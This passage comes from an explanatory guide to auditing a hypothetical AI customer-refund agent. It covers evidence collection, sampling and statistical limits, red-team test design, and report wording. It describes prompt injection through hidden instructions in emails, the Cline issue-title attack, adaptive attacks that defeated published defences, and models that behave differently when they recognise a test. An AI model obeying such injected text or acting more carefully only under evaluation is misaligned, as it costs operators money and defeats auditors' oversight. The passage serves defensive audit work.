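The auditor can store a copy of the prompt and settings with its cryptographic hash, which makes later changes easy to detect. Retrieval data is harder to preserve because it changes with every order, but the auditor can keep the records that the agent retrieved during each test, along with the time. The retailer should ask the supplier for a fixed version of the model, if one is offered, because the same product name may refer to different models in June and September.

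How much of this the auditor needs depends on where the retailer enforces the control. If the refund service checks approvals in its own code, a new model can't undo the check, and last month's evidence about the 101-euro refund remains valid. If the only control is a sentence in the system prompt, a change to any of the six could invalidate the evidence. Evidence about limits outside the model therefore lasts longer, which is a practical reason to put them there, apart from the security benefit.

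Recording everything doesn't guarantee that a second run will give the same answer, because the model may respond differently to the same email. Attack tests therefore need repeated trials.

### When the supplier gives no access

The retailer rents its model, and the scoping record already marks supply chain risks and poisoning as "applies, not examined". In NIST's vocabulary (Ross and Pillitteri), an assessor who could not get enough information to decide can record a finding of "other than satisfied". That finding also covers a control that failed, so the auditor should always add the reason. A buyer would respond very differently to "the supplier refused access to its training records" than to "the supplier keeps no training records".

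The auditor can still collect some evidence. Ross and Pillitteri let assessors reuse the results of product assessments by independent testing organisations. They point out that a product used in hundreds of thousands of systems can justify a deeper examination than any one customer would pay for. This argument fits large model suppliers well, but before relying on a supplier's report, the retailer's auditor has to check who wrote it, which model version it covers, when the work was done and what the assessors left out. A report the supplier wrote about itself belongs near the top of the evidence table, with the manager's statement, however long it is. A certificate for the supplier's management system doesn't identify the model the retailer is renting.

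The auditor can also test the model by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. This can reveal that the model follows hidden instructions, but it's a poor way to find poisoning. An attacker who tampers with training data may make the model misbehave only when an input contains a particular phrase, which the auditor would have to guess.

An auditor usually learns more by asking what happens if the supplier's model is bad. The auditor can assume that the model will request the worst refund it can and check whether the refund service limits the damage, which requires no access to the supplier. This doesn't help with every risk, because the supplier receives the customers' emails and the refund service can't control what happens to them afterwards. For that risk the retailer has the contract, which records the supplier's promises about its conduct but isn't evidence that the supplier keeps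 them.

### Design and operation

A control's design is sound if the control would achieve its purpose when working as described, and its operation is sound if it worked that way throughout the audit period. The auditor can judge the design of the approval rule from the policy, the code and a test or two, but needs evidence from the whole period to judge its operation.

The March afternoon was a failure of operation, because the rule was well designed and works now but was off for two hours. The 95-euro email is a failure of design, because the rule can operate perfectly all year and never apply to it. The retailer should address the first failure by making it harder for one administrator to switch off the check. It needs another control for the second, such as a limit on total refunds to one bank account.

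A test shows that a system met a requirement at the time of the test. A claim about operation means that the system met the requirement throughout a period, so a single failure in that period disproves it. An auditor who tested on only one day should therefore report on that day and on the design, and make a claim about the whole year only if the records support it.

If nobody asked for a large refund during those two hours, the refund records would contain no trace of the missing check. The log of settings changes would show it, provided the administrator couldn't edit that log. The auditor should therefore look at changes to the control as well as the transactions that passed through it.

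### A sample of 25 and a query over 4,000

Suppose the refund service paid 4,000 refunds above 100 euros during the year, and three of them, all from the March afternoon, had no approval. Each of the three is an exception, a case that did not meet the requirement. The auditor picks 25 of the 4,000 refunds at random and compares them with the approval records.

The sample misses all three exceptions only if all three are among the 3,975 refunds that the auditor didn't pick. The probability is

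(3,975 × 3,974 × 3,973) / (4,000 × 3,999 × 3,998) ≈ 0.981

so the auditor finds nothing about 98% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, the sample would have to contain about 2,500 refunds.

The same sample works much better when failures are common:

| Refunds without approval, out of 4,000 | Chance that a random sample of 25 misses them all |
|---|---|
| 3 | 98% |
| 40 | 78% |
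| 200 | 28% |
| 400 | 7% |

A clean sample of 25 is therefore decent evidence that staff don't routinely skip approvals, but almost no evidence that they never skipped one. The requirement covers any refund above 100 euros, so the auditor has to judge whether staff ever skipped an approval.

The auditor has little reason to sample for this requirement, because the refunds and approvals are already in a database. The auditor can query it for every refund above 100 euros that lacks an earlier approval from an authorised employee for the same order and amount. The query takes minutes and returns the three exceptions. If it didn't check the time of approval, an employee could hide exceptions by adding the missing approvals the week before the audit.

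The query finds only what is in the database. If staff can also pay refunds directly through the bank's website, the query will miss those payments, and the auditor will get a clean result from an incomplete set of refunds. The comparison with the bank statements guards against this. Wrong currency conversions or mislabelled amounts could also hide refunds from the query.

Sampling is still the right choice when a person has to look at each case. The database can show that an employee clicked "approve", but not whether the customer was owed the money. To check that, the auditor has to read the emails, the delivery records and the approver's notes, which might take ten minutes per refund. Reading all 4,000 would take about 667 hours, while reading 25 would take about four. If one in ten refunds was wrongly approved, a sample of 25 would very probably include at least one wrongly approved refund.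 The best plan for the refund agent is to query all the refunds for missing approvals and read a sample to check whether the approved refunds were owed.

### An audit by interview

In a published audit against ASVS, nearly all the evidence came from interviews. *A Software Security Assessment using OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard* (Eismont, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, audited DHIS2, an open-source health data platform used in 67 low- and middle-income countries. A team at the same university develops the platform's core, and local organisations install and configure it. Outside firms had run penetration tests on DHIS2, but nobody had audited it systematically.

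Eismont went through the 286 controls of ASVS 4.0 with five people from the DHIS2 project: a backend developer, a frontend developer, a security engineer, a release manager and an engineer who sets up installations. They did not see each other's answers during the interviews. Four of them first said which controls applied. The two developers then scored the applicable ones, and the security engineer gave an opinion on those still unresolved. A control passed if two of the three passed it, or if one passed it and the others skipped it.

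| Result | Controls |
|---|---|
| Met | 174 |
| Failed | 50 |
| Conflicting answers | 5 |
| Unknown | 29 |
| Not applicable | 28 |
| Total | 286 |

DHIS2 met 174 of the 258 applicable controls, or 67%. (The thesis later gives 178 as met, but only 174 fits the total.) If it also met all 34 undecided controls, the figure would be 81%. It failed 19 controls even at Level 1, which OWASP calls the bare minimum.

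Some of the 28 controls counted as not applicable matter for patients' data. Only 12 concern functions that DHIS2 lacks. The other 16, which cover things such as firewalls and server settings, are the responsibility of the local organisations. No one scored these 16, so "applies, not examined" would have been a more accurate label for them.

The interviews for the audit took 12.5 hours in total. A developer who scored 258 controls in about two hours had less than half a minute for each. Eismont acknowledges that participants scored on a "best-guess basis" and that some scores may be wrong. For example, the backend developer passed a control that requires digital signatures on automatic updates. The engineer who sets up installations had noted that the DHIS2 download came without a hash to check it against, but that engineer took no part in the scoring, and Eismont could not tell whether the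 remark also applied to updates. An auditor could probably have found out within minutes by downloading an update and checking it for a signature.

Another control requires passwords of at least 12 characters. The frontend developer marked DHIS2 as failing, while the backend developer marked it as passing because administrators can configure it to require 12. They may well have agreed about how the software behaves but disagreed about whether an available setting is enough. A test on a fresh installation would have shown the default minimum. The built-in administrator account raises the same problem. Local staff are supposed to disable it after setup, but the engineer said they often leave it enabled.

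The interviews still provided some useful evidence. The security engineer reported that the password-hashing function had a work factor of 10, where ASVS suggests 13. The work factor determines how slow it is to guess stolen passwords, and anyone can check its value in the code. The developers knew about many weaknesses and admitted to them, and I trust the 50 failures considerably more than the 174 passes. Asking several people also helped. The frontend developer alone left 104 controls unresolved and the backend developer 69, but 29 remained unknown after their answers were combined with the security engineer's.

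In April 2020 the security engineer rescored the failed controls, and the number of failures fell from 50 to 35. Many of the scores changed after real repairs to the software, but the engineer changed the score for secure development because the process was good enough for an open-source system. The drop therefore reflects both repairs and a more lenient reading of the standard, and a buyer who saw only the two totals could not tell how much each contributed.

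### Collecting evidence continuously

The DHIS2 results were out of date within half a year. An AI agent can change faster than that, and some researchers conclude that occasional audits can't work for agents. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that there aren't enough auditors, time or structured evidence to review every agent by hand. They want AI assurance to follow computer security, where many companies moved from periodic checklists to "posture management", in which software constantly checks the state of controls against set limits.

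Lupo and colleagues' framework starts with a claim, such as "a human approves every large refund", and links it to a risk or policy, a control and the evidence for that control. Software collects the evidence from different tools and marks each item as a success or failure. It then combines the results for claims into results for systems, organisations and groups of organisations. If a control fails, the claim that depends on it can fail too. The framework keeps the policy separate from the method of checking so that a company can reuse the same checks under another country's rules.

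Much of this would be easy to build for the refund agent and worth having. The retailer could run the query for unapproved refunds every night and learn about the March afternoon the next morning instead of at the end of the year. It could also compare the hash of the system prompt with the approved version every hour, and attempt a 101-euro refund after each software update. NIST restructured the procedures in the current edition of SP 800-53A partly to support automated tools and continuous monitoring, and publishes them in formats that software can read.

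There is less evidence for the framework itself. Lupo and colleagues compared 13 existing frameworks on a benchmark of readiness to support continuous assurance, and found them too dependent on documents. They scored their own framework at Level 4, "posture-ready", on the same benchmark. Since they derived the benchmark from their own model of how assurance should work, the score mainly shows that the framework fits the model. They also mapped the Australian government's AI guardrails to a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which shows that it is possible to break policy claims into checks. Neither exercise measures how many failures continuous checking catches that a yearly audit would miss.

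The argument that agents act too fast to audit seems weaker than the argument that they change too often. An agent that issues refunds in milliseconds still leaves records, and an auditor can query 4,000 of them as easily as if a person had created them. Yearly auditing is harder when an agent's prompt, tools and model all change between visits.

Reducing evidence to success or failure loses information, such as the email filter's false-positive rate. Missing data is a worse problem. If the connection to the refund database breaks, the nightly query may return no exceptions because it received no refund records, and a carelessly written script would report success. The retailer needs a separate "no evidence" outcome, much like the unknown status of 29 controls in the DHIS2 audit.

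Combining many checks makes false alarms more frequent. Suppose a claim depends on 50 independent checks, and each one wrongly reports a failure on 1% of days. If one failure is enough to fail the claim, the claim will wrongly fail on 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ of days, or about 40%. Staff would soon ignore the alarms, or loosen the checks until the alarms stopped.

People still have to answer other questions, however good the software is. A script can report that an employee approved 60 refunds in four minutes, which is useful to the retailer, but it can't establish what the employee considered before clicking or whether 100 euros is a sensible limit. NIST's 2014 guide allows software to ask staff interview questions and collect their answers, but those answers are still only statements, and an automated form is unlikely to ask the follow-up question that reveals the March outage.

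Someone also has to decide what to check. A nightly query for unapproved refunds above 100 euros will never find a claim split into refunds within that limit. The retailer can automate a check for split claims too, once a person has thought of this tactic.

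## Testing requirements about how a model behaves

The records and settings examined so far don't show whether the refund agent will obey an instruction hidden in a customer's email. To find out, the auditor has to send it such emails. An agent that obeys 5% of them would still pass a single test, answering the complaint and paying nothing, 95% of the time. It would pass ten such tests in a row about 60% of the time.

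### Why one passed test settles little

A language model can respond differently to the same email because the software that runs it usually chooses words partly at random. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), acknowledge that testers often need many trials to find improper behaviour in AI systems. They argue that this is an old problem. In the 1980s, a race condition in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. A race condition is a flaw that appears only when operations happen in a particular order, so a tester could run the machine many times without seeing it.

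They conclude that red teaming is one part of the testing that engineers have done on software for decades, and that testing AI requires some adaptation but no drastically different approach. For the refund agent, this means the auditor also has to run ordinary tests, because an agent that refused every refund would resist every thief but be useless to honest customers.

A single pass is even less informative because the attacker chooses the inputs. If each hostile email has a 1% chance of success, an attacker can send 100 at almost no cost and have a 63% chance of at least one payment. The attacker can also reuse the wording that worked, so the agent's average performance may matter less than its response to the worst email anyone can write.

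### The test procedure

The auditor has to define what counts as success for the attacker, fix the configuration, choose the attacks, repeat the trials, grade the results and report the uncertainty. OWASP's AI Testing Guide puts threat modelling before these steps and divides tests into application, model, infrastructure and data tests. The hidden-text test is mainly an application test, because its outcome depends on the email filter, the model and the refund service together.

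A more detailed plan is SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). The company designed it to comply with the testing protocol of AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization. It covers commercial products that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and it excludes standalone firewalls for agents. An auditor can borrow much of it but can't use a product's score as a result for the refund agent.

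For threat A, the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the refund service pays money into the attacker's account. The auditor should also count how often the model requests such a payment and the service refuses it. If the model makes 40 requests in 300 trials and the service refuses them all, the attack success rate is zero, but the retailer is relying entirely on the service's check to block these payments.

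The configuration has to stay the same throughout the test, because combined results from two system prompts don't describe either one. SecureIQLab installs each product with the vendor's recommended default settings, because companies commonly deploy them that way, and it discloses any deviation. The retailer's auditor should instead copy the settings the retailer uses. SecureIQLab also runs a "smoke test" before the attacks to confirm that the product intercepts traffic and writes logs. This check is worth copying because, if nobody has connected the test inbox to the agent, all 300 hostile emails will fail to produce a refund and the agent will appear secure without having been tested.

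SecureIQLab combines automated scripts, which run the same way on every product, with manual attacks by people who can improvise. Eight of its 32 test scenarios contain no attack and check whether a product blocks harmless material, such as an order number that resembles a password or a hostile message quoted for analysis. The refund agent needs similar tests. A customer might forward a scam email that mentions the retailer and ask whether it is genuine, and a filter that discards the message would leave the customer without an answer.

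In its account of adversarial testing, SecureIQLab says it runs each case for "multiple iterations" but doesn't specify how many. The auditor should choose the number in advance and report every run. Otherwise a retailer could keep testing until it got a clean result, meaning one with no successful attacks. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, a set of 100 trials has about a 37% chance of being clean, and a retailer that runs five sets has about a 90% chance of getting at least one clean set to show buyers.

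If the developers repair the agent after a failed test and the auditor resends the same emails, a clean result may show only that the developers fixed how the agent handles those emails. The auditor should hold back some attack texts for the retest or write new ones.

To grade each attack, SecureIQLab looks at whether the product blocked it and whether it logged it:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
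| Blocked and logged | 100% |
| Blocked, not logged | 75% |
| Logged, not blocked | 25% |
| Neither | 0% |

Giving some credit for logging makes sense when comparing products, because a security team can respond to an attack it knows about. But a product that logs every attack and blocks none would get 25% before weighting, the same as one that fully handles a quarter of the attacks and misses the rest. For threat A, the auditor should report payments separately, because a log entry may help the retailer recover 95 euros but doesn't stop the thief from getting the money.

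The auditor should also record why each attack failed. OWASP's *2. Input threats* recommends logging the input, any detection signals it triggered, the output and any blocking action. From these logs, the auditor can tell whether the filter stopped an email, or missed it and the model happened to ignore the instruction.

Finally, SecureIQLab lets vendors see the preliminary results and dispute them with evidence. It retests only where a vendor shows there was a configuration error, and applies any scoring adjustment to all vendors. The retailer should have the same opportunity to object, but the auditor needs to keep the original results. If a configuration error exists only in the test environment, the auditor has good reason to repeat the trials, but should report the error as a finding if the live system has it too.

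### What a clean result proves

Suppose the auditor runs n trials and the attack never succeeds. Let p be the chance that a single hostile email succeeds, and assume that p is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of a completely clean result is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

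p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of finding no failures in n tests would be below 5%. The limit is roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials with no success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

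For the refund agent, no successful attacks in 300 trials gives a 95% upper limit of 0.99% on the attack success rate. At that rate, 10,000 hostile emails would lead to about 99 payments, or 9,405 euros at 95 euros each. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 99. "No successes in 300 trials, 95% upper limit 0.99%" is therefore a more honest way to report the result than "0% attack success rate", which could lead readers to believe the agent is immune.

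The 95% means that auditors who always calculate limits this way will set them too low in at most 5% of audits, provided that the assumptions hold. It doesn't mean that this agent's rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.99%. That probability would also depend on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test.

To get the limit below 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995 clean trials, which would take a person about 100 hours to grade at two minutes each. A single success in 300 trials would raise the limit from 0.99% to about 1.57% (by the corresponding calculation for one success). Although that change is fairly small, the retailer should find out why the email worked.

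### Repeated texts and missed successes

An auditor with only 30 attack texts might send each one ten times to reach 300 trials. If the agent always responds to a given text in the same way, the nine repeats add no information, so the auditor has only 30 effective trials, with a limit of 9.5%.

The correct upper bound usually lies between 0.99% and 9.5%, because repeats of the same text are neither identical nor independent. A test with no failures can't show where in that range it falls, since 300 identical outcomes contain no variation from which to estimate the correlation between repeats. The cautious choice is to report 9.5%, along with the number of texts and repeats, so that readers can judge for themselves.

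With 300 trials, trying 300 different texts once each gives a better estimate of the average success rate across texts than repeating a smaller set. The texts need to differ substantially, because 300 versions of one sentence may work or fail together. Repeats help find texts that work only some of the time. A text with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

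If any attack succeeds, the auditor should report the results for each text as well as the total. Suppose 29 of the 30 texts never work and one works in six of its ten trials. The overall success rate is 6 in 300, or 2%. An attacker who discovers that text will use only that one and succeed around 60% of the time.

The limits also assume that the auditor notices every success. If an automated grader detects only 90% of them, a report of no successes limits the rate of *detected* successes, 0.9p, to 0.99%, so the limit on p is 0.99% / 0.9 = 1.10%. If the grader detects half, the limit is about 1.99%. The corrections can also combine. If the 300 trials were effectively 30 and the grader detects 90% of successes, the limit is 10.6%, more than ten times the original 0.99%.

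To estimate the detection rate, the auditor can test the grader on attacks that people have already confirmed as successful, though the estimate may not apply to new attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn that automated graders can be unreliable because they are themselves machine learning models, which hostile text can fool. The researchers checked by hand that the attacks in their own study had not succeeded merely by exploiting the scoring.

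Checking reported successes by hand removes false alarms, but it doesn't find successes the grader missed. To find those, someone has to read a sample of the trials graded as failures. With threat A, the auditor can mostly avoid the problem by checking the refund service's records for a payment to the attacker's account, which doesn't require a model to interpret the conversation.

Threat B, the leaked address, is harder to test. SecureIQLab puts "canary values" into its test environment to detect leaks. These are invented data that should never appear in an output. The retailer's auditor could create a customer with a unique false address and search every payment reference and outgoing email for it. An exact search would miss an address that the agent had abbreviated or translated, so someone would still have to read some of the outputs.

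### Attacks outside the test set

These limits don't cover attacks of a different kind from those tested. The formula treats the emails as a random sample from a larger collection of possible attacks, and the limit applies only to the average success rate in that collection. An attacker doesn't draw emails at random from the collection and may write a different kind. Running 30,000 trials instead of 300 makes the limit more precise for the original collection, but the success rate of a new kind of attack could still be anything up to 100%.

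Nasr and colleagues showed how large this difference can be. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, usually after tests with fixed sets of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence and adjusts until they work. These succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The table gives some of the results in general terms.

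| Type of defence | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions that remind the model of its task | Above 95% for two defences against injection, which had allowed as little as 1% with fixed attacks |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | 96% for a defence that had reported 2% on a fixed set |
| A separate filter for hostile text | Above 90% for three filters and 71% for a fourth |
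| A hidden check unknown to the attacker | 76% for one such defence, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked |

The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. In a selected subset of the tests, an automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them, meaning that at least one person defeated the defence in each test. One success is also enough against the refund agent, since the retailer loses money even if the other 499 people fail.

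These percentages aren't forecasts for the refund agent. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in their automated tests of the filters, the attacker received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Someone writing to the retailer sees only a reply and perhaps a payment. The 90% figures also measure success after a search for attacks that work, so an auditor shouldn't compare them directly with a success rate per email. The researchers warn that their figures aren't necessarily comparable between defences, and a newer model may do better than those they tested. But the human participants often succeeded with limited information, so the retailer can't assume that an attacker who knows little about the system will fail.

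Other researchers have found much the same thing. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences meant to protect agents from the type of attack in threat A. They bypassed all eight, with success rates consistently above 50%.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a later benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another over several rounds. The attacker sees the earlier responses and can change its approach, while the defender treats each message as new. When the researchers counted only the first message, attacks succeeded between 0% and 1% of the time. An auditor who tried each attack only once could therefore report an excellent result without testing what happens when the attacker tries again. The refund agent is in much the same position as the defender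 if it treats every email as new.

In an adaptive test, each attempt depends on what the testers learned from earlier ones, so the trials aren't independent and the formula doesn't apply. The auditor should instead describe the testers' effort and its result. For example, the report might say that three experienced testers knew the filter's settings, had 40 hours and 2,000 attempts, and failed to obtain a payment. A buyer can compare that with the effort a real thief might make to steal 95 euros at a time. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence, since a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once the secret gets out.

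Even a strong adaptive test can't prove that the agent is secure. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Verification standards may not require tests this demanding. The March 2026 draft of the AISVS chapter on resistance to attack, *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, required tests with known attack techniques at Level 1 for models with high-risk functions. It required adaptive attacks only at Level 3. An auditor working at Level 2, the level recommended for the refund agent, could therefore have met the draft's requirements with the kind of fixed test that gave misleading results for the 12 defences.

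The draft's Level 3 requirement also compared a model with its earlier releases. Adaptive attacks had to confirm that there was "no measurable robustness loss across releases", so a new version would pass if 60% of attacks succeeded against it and 60% had succeeded against the old one.

### When the model can recognise a test

All of these tests rely on the agent behaving the same way during testing as with real customers. It may behave differently even if nobody intended it to. In a test environment, every customer account might have been created on the same afternoon, and the orders might have round prices and names such as "Test 14". If the agent responds more cautiously to emails with these signs, the auditor measures that cautious behaviour.

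In the worst case, the agent might obey 5% of the hostile emails that look real but none that look like tests. The auditor could run 2,995 trials without a failure and report an upper limit below 0.1% on the failure rate, even though the rate in live use was 50 times higher. More trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

The March draft of AISVS addressed this in requirement 11.1.5, which called for assessments of "evaluation awareness", the possibility that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. But it was a Level 3 requirement, so it wouldn't have applied to the refund agent at Level 2. It also required only that someone carry out the assessment, so a model that behaved very differently under test could still have met it.

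The test detection requirement appeared in a draft of AISVS but may not be in version 1.0, because OWASP made large cuts before the release. OWASP's overview of version 1.0 lists a chapter called "Adversarial Robustness" but doesn't mention test detection. Buyers who care about the problem shouldn't assume that anyone has checked for it just because a system conforms to AISVS 1.0. They can ask for the exact requirement and the results, or write the check into the contract.

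An auditor can check for the problem by varying how realistic the test is. Suppose the auditor takes 300 hostile emails and randomly assigns 150 to come from obvious test accounts and 150 to imitate genuine complaints, with plausible orders and delivery histories. The agent obeys none of the first group and nine of the second. If realism made no difference, all nine would fall in the realistic group less than once in 500 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor should then disregard the results from the obvious tests.

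Equal results in the two groups would be less informative, because both groups might still look like tests to the model. With the retailer's permission, the auditor could also plant a few dozen hostile emails in the live inbox and have any payments go to an account the auditor controls. This is the most realistic test available, and the retailer loses no money if an attack succeeds, because the auditor returns it. But so few emails give only a loose limit on how often attacks succeed, and the retailer needs to make sure that customers' real data can't leak during the test.

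### Verifying limits outside the model

The auditor can avoid much of this uncertainty by assuming the worst about the model, as with the supplier that gave no access, and verifying the permissions, payment limits and approvals that ordinary software enforces.

A security incident from February 2026 shows why this assumption is useful. According to *The First Real Standard for AI Security (2026)*, the researcher Adnan Khan demonstrated that someone could compromise releases of Cline, an AI coding tool, by putting instructions in the title of a problem report. The model that read the title could install software, and the attack could then reach the credentials that Cline used to publish its product. A better filter might have stopped that particular title, but the wording would have mattered much less if the job that read strangers' reports had been unable to install software or reach those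 credentials.

Suppose the retailer adds a daily cap for the refund agent, so that the refund service pays out at most 2,000 euros a day without human approval, whatever the model requests. The table shows the loss if 10,000 hostile emails arrive on one day, each asking for 95 euros, and nobody notices.

| Share of emails that fool the model | Loss without a cap | Loss with a cap of 2,000 euros |
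|---|---|---|
| 0.99% | 9,405 euros | 1,995 euros |
| 50% | 475,000 euros | 1,995 euros |
| 90% | 855,000 euros | 1,995 euros |

With the cap, the retailer's maximum loss doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks, or on whether the model can recognise a test. The auditor can express the claim as a statement about every possible model output m:

for every m, unapproved payments in one day ≤ 2,000 euros

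An auditor can establish this from the refund service's code by showing that every payment passes through a function that checks the running total. Retailers can make the proof easier by keeping that function short. Such a proof is possible despite Rice's theorem, which Spring and Bawa invoke to argue that nobody can prove interesting properties of programs in general. The theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs.

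The auditor still has to check how the service enforces the cap. Two requests for 95 euros each might arrive at the same moment when the day's total is 1,900 euros. If the service checks both before updating the total, each payment appears to bring the total to only 1,995, so the service pays both and the total reaches 2,090. This is a race condition like the one in the Therac-25. A simple test would probably miss it, so the auditor should confirm from the code that the service checks and updates the total in one indivisible step, then test this by sending many requests at once. The agent's account must also have no permission to change the cap, and the retailer must be running the same code that the auditor read.

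Restricting where refunds go could do even more against threat A. If the refund service pays only into the account the customer paid from, even a convincing email can't get money sent to a stranger's account. A dishonest customer could still get a refund for a parcel that arrived, so the retailer needs the cap as well.

Restricting the agent to the record of the customer who wrote the email does the same for threat B. The software has to confirm who wrote the email before it opens the record, because a sender can forge the address on an email.

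Limits like these can delay refunds for honest customers. An attacker who can't steal more than 2,000 euros may still use up the cap by nine in the morning, and an employee would then have to approve any further refunds. The retailer might accept such delays for one day but not for a month.

Beard reports that AISVS 1.0 includes several controls of this kind for agents, among them tool isolation and a kill switch, which lets a person stop the agent. The OWASP GenAI Security Project announced a separate Agent Control Standard in September 2026. A kill switch is easy to test during an audit, but it limits losses only after somebody notices the attack. If the retailer takes six hours to notice, the auditor has to count six hours of payments even if the switch works instantly.

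Human approval is also outside the model, but an auditor can prove less about it than about a cap. A draft HITRUST requirement has assessors confirm that the application lets a human operator evaluate the model's outputs and intervene in its actions. This proves that an employee could stop a bad refund, but whether they would depends partly on what the approval screen shows. If it shows only the agent's summary, "parcel lost, claim verified", an agent that has been deceived may mislead the employee too. The screen should show the original email and the delivery record, taken directly from the retailer's systems.

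The auditor can test the employees by planting false claims among the real ones. If they reject all 60 planted claims, the same formula gives an upper limit of 4.9% on the share they would wrongly approve. Again, this limit may not hold for kinds of claims the auditor didn't try. The employees may be more careful if they know about the test, so the retailer shouldn't announce the date.

Controls outside the model can't practically limit some of the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent emails a customer that the retailer will replace a 900-euro bicycle free of charge. No payment is made, so the cap and the rule about the recipient don't apply, but the retailer may have to keep the promise or deal with an angry customer. The retailer could have an employee read every reply before it goes out, but then using an agent would save little. Otherwise, the auditor has to test the agent's replies and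 report how many were tested, how they were chosen and the highest error rate that the results can't rule out.

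## Writing the audit report and deciding what may be certified

Suppose a second retailer is considering licensing the refund agent and asks whether anyone has audited it. The retailer will see a report, or perhaps only a certificate, and must judge from the wording how far to trust the agent, without ever seeing the code, the query over 4,000 refunds or the 300 hostile emails.

### What the report has to list

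Penetration testers traditionally report by exception, listing only what failed. In *監査と認証*, the Japanese translation of the ASVS 5.0 chapter on assessment and certification, OWASP asks anyone who verifies an application against ASVS for a fuller report. The auditor has to state the scope, summarise every requirement checked, record the exceptions and explain how to fix them. The report also has to list requirements that do not apply, such as those on login sessions for a service that keeps no sessions. If the audit leaves out any other requirements, the auditor has to give an opinion on the reasons.

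Only the fuller report can support a claim of conformity. Suppose the retailer and the auditor agree on a list of 100 requirements, with these results:

| Result | Requirements | Would a penetration test report list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 82 | No |
| Exception | 6 | Yes, if the tester found them |
| Not applicable | 7 | No |
| Applies, not examined | 5 | No |

A requirement that is missing from the penetration test report could have any of the four results, because the tester may also have overlooked a failure. A claim of conformity covers every requirement r in the set A of those that apply:

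for every r in A, the agent meets r

If a tester reports no failure of requirement r, that does not establish that the agent meets r. Once the retailer repairs the six faults, the next penetration test report may be empty, and a buyer could easily mistake it for a perfect score. The fuller report would show that the agent meets 88 of the 93 applicable requirements and that whether it meets the other five is unknown. The retailer can then claim conformity with those 88, provided it names them.

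If the retailer dropped the five from the scope to reach 100%, that would be harder to hide, because OWASP's rule about reasons would require the auditor to write that the supplier refused access.

The two reports also need different evidence. A penetration tester keeps proof of the attacks that worked. *Assessment and Certification*, a page from OWASP's standard for software supply chains, calls for enough evidence to show that each verified practice was in place if the result is disputed, so the auditor has to keep proof of the passes as well. For ASVS, OWASP describes keeping working papers, screenshots, scripts and test logs as normal practice, particularly at Levels 2 and 3. It also wants testers to have the source code, the documentation and access to the developers, because testing without them wastes time and misses faults.

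Part of the refund agent's report might look like this:

| Requirement | Result | How the auditor checked |
|---|---|---|
| A human approves every refund above 100 euros (auditor's own) | Exception: 3 of 4,000, all on one afternoon in March | Read the code, attempted refunds, queried the year's records |
| v1.0-C9.4.3, with a maximum interval of 90 days | Met | Read the expiry dates, tried an expired key |
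| Vector database requirements | Not applicable: the agent has no vector index | Read the code and settings |
| Training data requirements | Apply, not examined: the supplier refused access | Asked the supplier in writing |
| Refunds for one order cannot pass 100 euros in total without approval (auditor's own) | Not met | Submitted two claims of 95 euros for one order |

A penetration tester would probably have found the last fault but might have missed the first, because it did not show in the agent's current behaviour.

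*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar contents for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models, and adds a statement of how much assurance the auditor is giving, any reservations, and the reasoning behind each conclusion. The company's board would receive the full report, and outsiders would receive a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. That confirmation matters to the licence buyer because a retailer that wrote its own summary could leave out the afternoon in March.

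### Two conclusions about the refund agent

The evidence supports this conclusion. The words in bold limit what it claims.

> On 12 January we tested **release 4.2** of the refund agent. With the approval check switched on, the refund service refused every refund above **100 euros** that **we attempted** without a recorded human approval. In the **previous calendar year** it paid 4,000 refunds above that amount, **three of them without approval**. None of **300 different emails** with hidden instructions led to a payment (the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 0.99%, **for emails of the kinds we tested**). We **did not examine** the model's supplier.

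The retailer's marketing department might prefer this one:

> The refund agent **is secure** against prompt injection. A human **always** approves **large** refunds. The agent **fully complies** with AISVS and is **certified by OWASP**.

| Words | Why the evidence doesn't support them |
|---|---|
| "is secure" | The claim covers attacks that nobody has tried, and later versions of the agent |
| "always" | The refund records contain three counterexamples |
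| "large" | A reader can't tell that a 95-euro refund needs no approval |
| "fully complies" | The auditor left some requirements unexamined, and the sentence gives neither a version nor a level |
| "certified by OWASP" | OWASP certifies nobody |

The marketing version makes two claims that don't belong in an audit report, though it is shorter, easier to read and mostly sounds like an auditor's writing. "Always" is false. "Is secure" is harder to refute, since nobody has shown that the agent is insecure, but an audit conclusion needs evidence in its favour.

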